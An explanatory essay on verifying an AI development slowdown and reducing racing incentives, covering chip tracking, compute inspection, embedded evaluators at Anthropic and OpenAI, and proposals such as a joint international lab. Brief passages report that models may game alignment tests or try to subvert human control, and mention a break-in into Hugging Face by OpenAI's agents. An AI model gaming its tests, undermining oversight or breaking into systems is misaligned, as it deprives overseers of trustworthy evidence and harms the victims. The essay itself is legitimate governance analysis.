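Companies or governments that agree to slow down could limit chips, training runs, research staff, the measured capability of models, or the use of AI to do research. They can rely on such a limit only if there is *verification*, a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | What could escape notice |
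|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, buildings, power supplies and the chips themselves | Chips at undeclared sites, and better use of the same chips |
| Training runs | Computer logs, network traffic and power use at declared sites | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Research staff | Payrolls and interviews | What people work on, and how much of it AI does for them |
| Measured capability | Test scores | Models the inspector never sees, and abilities the tests miss |
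| AI-run research | Records of which models work on which projects, and from what date | New ideas and small experiments |

Chips are the easiest of these to count, but a country with a fixed number of them can still build more capable models by using them better. AI-run research is much closer to what worries Amodei, and almost none of it can be seen from outside the lab.

A cap on research staff would not limit the part of their work that AI now does. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they try far more. Another Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's recent acceleration. A cap might therefore still slow a company, though probably by less as AI does more of the work.

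The capability thresholds that Amodei prefers are harder to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to determine whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to game the tests.

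### Counting chips and data centres

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They judge such tracking technically sufficient, but nobody has finished working out how to implement it. Several governments would have to cooperate, and China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection too.

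Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all Nvidia H100s, they would draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

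Researchers already find large data centres from outside by combining satellite images with building permits and company documents. Satellite images are reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and much less reliable for smaller sites. A government that tried to hide a site could probably hide one above that size, though Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide.

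How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals they compare would forbid training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would need about three days to reach the lowest limit and eight years to reach the highest. Inspectors who could find only larger sites would be sufficient for the highest limit but of little use for the lowest.

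Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so they gradually weaken any limit based on compute alone. Nobody knows how fast this will happen. If a dangerous ability took 10^27 operations today and the requirement halved every year, five years from now it would take about 3 × 10^25. The site that would have needed eight years could then do it in three months. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect more and smaller sites each time. They could also restrict research on algorithms, which is even harder to observe than a small data centre.

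### Checking a training run

A developer can report a large training run to a regulator, with the number of chips, the expected duration and the purpose. The European Union's AI Act already requires a limited form of reporting, in which developers notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. But a report contains only what the developer chooses to disclose, and rivals do not receive it.

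Inspectors can visit the data centre to check whether the report is plausible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", and nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. But inspections take a lot of labour, and occasional visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

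Inspectors could find out what the chips did by rerunning some of the work. Monitoring equipment would record traces of everything the data centre computed, and the developer would declare what each segment of the work was. The inspectors would then pick segments at random, repeat them and compare the results. They would not need to repeat many. If forbidden work made up 1% of the segments, inspectors who reran 100 segments would miss it 37% of the time, and those who reran 300 would miss it only 5% of the time.

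*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre's AI computers and the outside world. The recording would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but only if it was complete, and methods for ensuring that are still being researched. Inspectors would also need further methods to show that the declared computations were correct and complied with the agreement.

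The Oxford Martin School report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. New security features in AI chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. Separate devices attached to the network might take only several months to design, build and install. These estimates assume that governments want the equipment and will pay for it.

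Harack and colleagues were much more pessimistic about AI-enabled weapons, where they expected verification to still be limited after five years. The ban on autonomous weapons that Leo XIV wants may therefore be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector who could read everything on a data centre's computers would learn the training methods the owner most wants to keep from competitors. If armed forces or intelligence agencies used the same computers, the inspector might learn state secrets too. The American and Chinese governments would both fear this, as the Soviet government did during the Cold War.

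Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. It would work as follows:

1. Equipment at a developer's data centre turns the record of each computation into a short code, called a *cryptographic commitment*. The code does not reveal the data, but the developer cannot later substitute different data without creating a mismatch.
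2. The developer sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment.
4. They run the other country's tests, which that country can keep secret so that the developer cannot prepare for them.
5. Only the results come out.

China would learn, for example, that an American training run had stayed below the agreed limit, but not how the Americans had designed the model.

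Some leading chips already support *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. The complete system is still at the research stage. Both countries would have to trust every machine in it, and nobody can fully examine the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest building some of the checking equipment from older, simpler chips, which the two countries could make together. They also call for more research into whether confidential computing could withstand extremely sophisticated attacks.

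Easier precautions could help in the meantime. Governments can keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that a later inspection exposes less. They could also delay inspectors' access to records until the information has lost some of its value. But delay is risky, because restraint can break down if a rival's cheating stays hidden for too long.

### Evaluators inside the companies

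Embedded evaluators are a simpler way to reduce the secrecy problem. A few outsiders see private information and publish their conclusions. This method has been in use only since the autumn of 2026.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR employees' risk analysis, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

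Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It conceded that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for money has a reason not to annoy them.

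OpenAI followed on narrower terms. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce is sending staff for six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

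Critics quickly noticed the restrictions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's employee messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

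Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The other companies that signed the White House accord have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is a looser promise than one of employee-like access.

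None of these companies invited evaluators specifically to check a pause. But METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had kept the same rule, without revealing technical details.

### The models outsiders do not see

Outside evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests would be just as inadequate for checking a slowdown, because a company can stop releasing models while its staff use a better, unreleased one to build its successor.

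METR has provided the best evidence so far about this hidden period. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa points out the value of knowing the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With that date, an evaluator can place an unreleased model on the same timeline as released models.

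In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

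Even with this access, METR could not measure the speed of progress precisely. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic had promised to keep progress below 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic had broken the promise. This is a serious problem for *pacing* if the term means an agreed rate of progress.

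Readers outside Anthropic cannot check METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but because of the redactions, a rival has to take METR's word.

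Anthropic had more power over an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The company could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access may publish a smaller share of what they know.

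METR published its judgment on the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. The leading American companies are probably no more than four months apart. If a check on a pause took as long, a company that cheated could erase a rival's entire lead before the rival found out.

### Employees who report violations

Employees may notice a violation that inspectors miss. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include protection for whistleblowers. California's law on safety frameworks already protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it might not protect someone who reported only that a company had broken a voluntary pause.

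Large projects are harder to keep secret. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 200 such people has an 87% chance of producing at least one report, compared with 10% for a project with ten. These numbers are only illustrative. A report can also come very late. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after his government had signed the ban on such weapons.

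Whistleblowing is also more dangerous between states than between companies. A Californian engineer who tells a regulator about a secret training run risks their career, while a researcher who tells a foreign government might face prosecution for espionage. Harack and colleagues think states could set up checks that rely on people fairly quickly, but these would be too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

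### Which slowdown is easiest to check today?

Between companies, the easiest slowdown to verify is a halt to specified large training runs. An evaluator who already receives *checkpoints*, the saved versions of a model during training, can see when they stop arriving. The evaluator also needs a list of the company's other large runs to check that a new one hasn't replaced the halted one. The next easiest to verify is a waiting period before a new model is used for research, because the evaluator can check dates and records of who used the model. In both cases the evaluator can publish a short finding that gives competitors very little help. OpenAI would have to give its assessors wider access than they have now.

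Governments would find these rules much harder to check, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its best laboratory. The easiest limit for them to check is a cruder one, switching off an agreed share of the chips at large, declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can continuously verify that chips are powered off, and they regard shutting a whole facility as a reliable last resort. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips had been computing, so they would learn few secrets.

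Switching off chips would seriously disrupt AI services, because the chips used for training also serve customers. If each country switched off half its chips, a developer could keep training on the other half by serving fewer people, so the agreement would slow AI development without stopping it. Each government would also have to let in the other's inspectors, and in the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on even a few inspections a year. Researchers would also keep improving their algorithms, so the chips still running would become more useful every month.

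## Could AI development be taken out of competition?

A pause temporarily stops developers from competing but leaves their incentives to compete in place. During the pause, everybody knows that the developer that gets ahead afterward will still gain customers, profits and perhaps a military advantage. Several proposals try to change what competitors stand to win or lose.

### Changing the prizes

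In the low-risk version of the game between Alder and Birch, a developer that raced alone got 100 and the one that paused got 10, so both raced. The table below changes only those two prizes. The chance of disaster is still 20% if one races and 30% if both do.

| Lone racer's prize | Pauser's prize | Alder's payoff if Birch pauses | Alder's payoff if Birch races | Alder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
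| 100 | 10 | Race 80, Pause 50 | Race 35, Pause 8 | Race |
| 100 | 50 | Race 80, Pause 50 | Race 35, Pause 40 | Do the opposite of Birch |
| 60 | 10 | Race 48, Pause 50 | Race 35, Pause 8 | Match Birch |
| 60 | 50 | Race 48, Pause 50 | Race 35, Pause 40 | Pause |

A better second prize removes Alder's fear of losing, but Alder would still race if Birch paused. With a smaller first prize, Alder is no longer tempted to break a joint pause, but it would still race if it expected Birch to race. If the winner gives the loser 40, as in the last row, both motives for racing disappear.

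Companies could write such a transfer into a contract. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that agreements to distribute the winner's economic gains could make the collective action problem less severe. But the winner would have to pay after it had won. A court could probably force a company to pay, but not a government with superintelligent AI. A share of the profits will also do little to reassure a government that fears for its nuclear deterrent.

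Access to the technology might do more to reassure a state that fears falling behind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that falling behind could have smaller strategic consequences if a neutral coalition had its own advanced AI. The coalition's models would have to be close to the frontier, and somebody would have to pay for them or persuade whoever is ahead to share them.

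Persuasion could also change what competitors expect to gain or lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If leaders came to share this doubt, winning would look less valuable and losing less frightening, without anyone having to transfer anything.

### Profit sharing at OpenAI

OpenAI has put more money behind benefit sharing than most of these proposals call for, but the money goes to charity rather than to its rivals. Until October 2025, it capped investors' profits and reserved anything above the caps for the nonprofit that controlled it. It then restructured and dropped the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts the nonprofit's new stake at 26% of the company, a share then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announces that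 the nonprofit will initially commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

The caps had limited what investors could gain from an overwhelming victory, the prize that makes racing most tempting. The new stake rises with the company's value instead. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the original restructuring plan, worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. The arrangement also does nothing to make second place more acceptable to Anthropic or Google.

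The restructuring did include one legal safeguard. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

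### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. Because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The details, presumably including control and funding, would be settled in case-by-case agreements.

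If rivals believed this promise, a careful company in the lead could slow down near the end without expecting OpenAI to overtake it. OpenAI would also have a part in the winning project. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough. When two companies are a few months apart, each may have a better-than-even chance of success, and each can claim that the other is not clearly first.

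The promise in OpenAI's charter barely survives. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general got the company to commit to using the charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the company agreed to publish the charter, and the text was still on its website in August 2026. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

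*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, left out the promise. Euronews (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since Altman did not withdraw the charter and expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. But in September, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that it stood by the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on the promise and slow down.

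Keeping it might also break antitrust law, as a joint pause might. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September lawsuit against the leading developers cites Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. So far the companies have cooperated much more loosely. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, Yildirim (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of policy said in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

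### What would a "CERN for AI" do?

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several projects that people mean by a "CERN for AI". One would supply computing power to any large research project, another would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and a third would study how to understand and control AI systems. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues that the label covers incompatible things. It cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the name.

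Whether the laboratory would reduce racing depends mainly on whether anyone outside it may keep building frontier models. If others may, a laboratory that also builds them is one more competitor.

The European versions are mostly of this kind. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank CFG, proposes a body controlled by its member countries and set up as a Joint Undertaking, an existing EU legal form. Its members would at first be the EU and its close research partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the body would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to compete with the leading private companies by 2026. Such a laboratory would answer to governments and might make Europe less dependent on American firms, but it would be trying to catch up with the leading companies.

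Europe has announced AI funding with references to CERN but has not built a comparable laboratory. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced €200 billion of AI investment, including very large data centres called gigafactories, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN, whose members built their laboratory on a binding treaty. Researchers were still calling for a single European centre in February 2026, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

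### A laboratory with exclusive rights

Other proposals would confine frontier development to a single project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes putting all frontier training in one facility under an international agency, and letting countries accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they sign a verifiable commitment to safe practices. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* also favours merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Giving one laboratory exclusive rights would, like the Baruch Plan, make dangerous work by anyone else a violation in itself.

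Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most concrete design, while warning that many of its details are probably wrong. It models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would forbid frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work.

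Members would pay by buying shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half of it divided equally and half by population. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%.

Under this arrangement, companies would work on contract instead of racing for the market, and each member country would get a guaranteed share of the proceeds, whoever made the breakthrough. Because members would not compete with each other, the project could stop for a few months at a dangerous point without any member falling behind another.

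China would not be a founder but could join later. If it bought no shares but agreed to stop training frontier models, it would get cheap access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. With about a sixth of the world's population, it would also receive roughly 1% of the shares. That is a weak offer to a country whose best models are months behind America's, and China would have to trust the sovereignty promise after the other side had built superintelligence. If China refused, the project would have replaced several American competitors with one much larger, American-led one.

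The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to put it decisively ahead. Forethought accepts faster AI development in exchange for more control over when to stop. This tradeoff is bad if the project loses the ability to stop or if a rival responds with a larger effort.

American leaders would need a reason to join. Forethought suggests shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and notes that countries essential to chipmaking could threaten to withhold equipment. It thinks the idea has a better chance if American leaders believe an intelligence explosion is near. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to use a joint laboratory to induce countries to sign a safety treaty. This might attract countries with little AI of their own, but the United States has the least need for such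 a laboratory.

Some developers like the general idea. When Hassabis backed a joint pause at Davos, he added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But no government has founded an exclusive laboratory. Such a laboratory would need the same verification as a moratorium, because inspectors would still have to find secret training runs elsewhere.

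### Making accidents expensive

Liability would leave the companies competing but make them pay for the danger they create. Courts would enforce it, and the developers' insurers and eventually their customers would share the cost. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* predicts that legal penalties would sharply reduce some developers' temptation to defect.

But a ruined company cannot pay damages. In the low-risk game, Alder expects to gain 30 by racing while Birch pauses, and it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so damages would have to exceed 150 to deter it. The most it could win is 100.

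Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that expected a one-in-five chance of paying out 150 would charge at least 30 in advance. Alder would pay that premium before it raced, whether or not it could have paid the damages later. The insurer would also want to inspect Alder's safeguards and could charge less if they were good.

Insurance works only for losses small enough for insurers to cover. No insurer could pay for a collapse of the internet, and nobody would be left to file a claim after human extinction. Governments could also exempt their own projects. Liability works much better for accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim and the responsible company are both known. But even then, a developer that promptly reports an accident supplies evidence against itself.

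The design of the penalty matters too. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models an AI race mathematically and finds that both rewards and punishments can make behaviour safer, but that either can do harm if regulators introduce it carelessly. A flat premium, for example, would give careful developers no advantage over reckless ones and burden the smallest developers most.

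### Public computing power and shared data

In paragraph 108 of the encyclical, Leo XIV argues that data come from many contributors, so private owners should not have sole control of them. He wants societies to manage data "as a common or shared good". In the next paragraph, he asks for universal access to the technology and to the education needed to use it. He does not say who should run or pay for this, though the obvious candidates are public bodies and taxpayers.

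Shared data would give companies one less thing to race for, but they would still compete over chips and algorithms, probably harder than before. Shared data and cheap public computing power would also help newcomers, some of whom might try to reach the frontier.

A public provider could lend chips and data to hospitals, universities and small companies on condition that they did not train frontier models, and cut off anyone who broke the rule. This would give more people a say in how AI develops without increasing the number of developers competing to build the most powerful system.

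The United States already has a public programme of roughly this kind. Fermilab's *Collaborative project opportunities in the Genesis Mission* describes a national initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which includes an American Science Cloud. Berkeley Lab lists itself as a partner in 39 projects led by other national laboratories, universities and companies, although some funding agreements were not yet final. These projects apply AI to subjects such as plant genetics and may spread its benefits, but they give OpenAI and Anthropic no reason to slow down.

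A public laboratory devoted to safety would do more for a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes it easier for rivals to hold back, and a laboratory that trained no frontier models would not join the race itself. Chatham House points out that such a body would need privileged access to the companies' most advanced models, as well as computing power and lasting funds. The companies would have to grant that access voluntarily, or a law would have to require it.

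### More voices or fewer racers?

Leo XIV wants AI free of monopolies and restored to "the plurality of human cultures". But in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding competitors usually increases the danger. Merging the three leading American companies would end the race between them but give one organisation enormous power.

Opponents of merging have good reason to fear that power. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, threatening Americans as well as foreigners. Euronews reports that Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the solution is for nobody to have the ring. A single laboratory could also make a mistake that no outsider could notice, because nobody else would be working on comparable systems.

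Supporters can reply that a few private companies already hold most of the power and voters cannot remove their executives, whereas a joint project could at least have rules. Forethought proposes encrypting the models, dividing them among the founders and giving each founder's leaders a switch that could shut down the data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and plans for responding to any attempt to seize power from within. These precautions are sensible, but shutting down the data centres would not erase what American engineers had learned, and half the data centres would be on American soil.

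The protection could be weak under the voting rules. Only countries would vote, and routine decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought all the shares on sale and those shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the consent of five of the other eight founders, who are all American allies or close partners.

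Leo's images suggest a way to reduce the conflict. He contrasts the Tower of Babel, with its "single technology, a single direction", with the rebuilding of Jerusalem under Nehemiah, who gave each family a section of the wall. The Arms Control Association article stresses that this work was decentralised and slower. But the families shared the work and the decisions on one project rather than competing to finish rival walls, so plurality in Leo's sense does not require many companies racing to build superintelligence.

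Regulators could follow the same principle when they break up a monopoly. They might separate a company's frontier laboratory from its consumer products and require the laboratory to supply other firms on equal terms. That would increase competition in the use of AI without adding a frontier developer. Governments could also limit frontier training to one project but let many countries and communities adapt its models and challenge its decisions.

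Forethought's proposed group of nine founding countries would not meet Leo's standard. He says in paragraph 109 that communities should be able to make choices, not merely oversee standards set elsewhere, and Forethought calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Forethought chose those countries, and gave the United States a majority, because it doubted that the US government would accept anything else. A project with equal votes for every country would come much closer to what Leo wants, but the strongest developers would probably stay outside it and keep competing.
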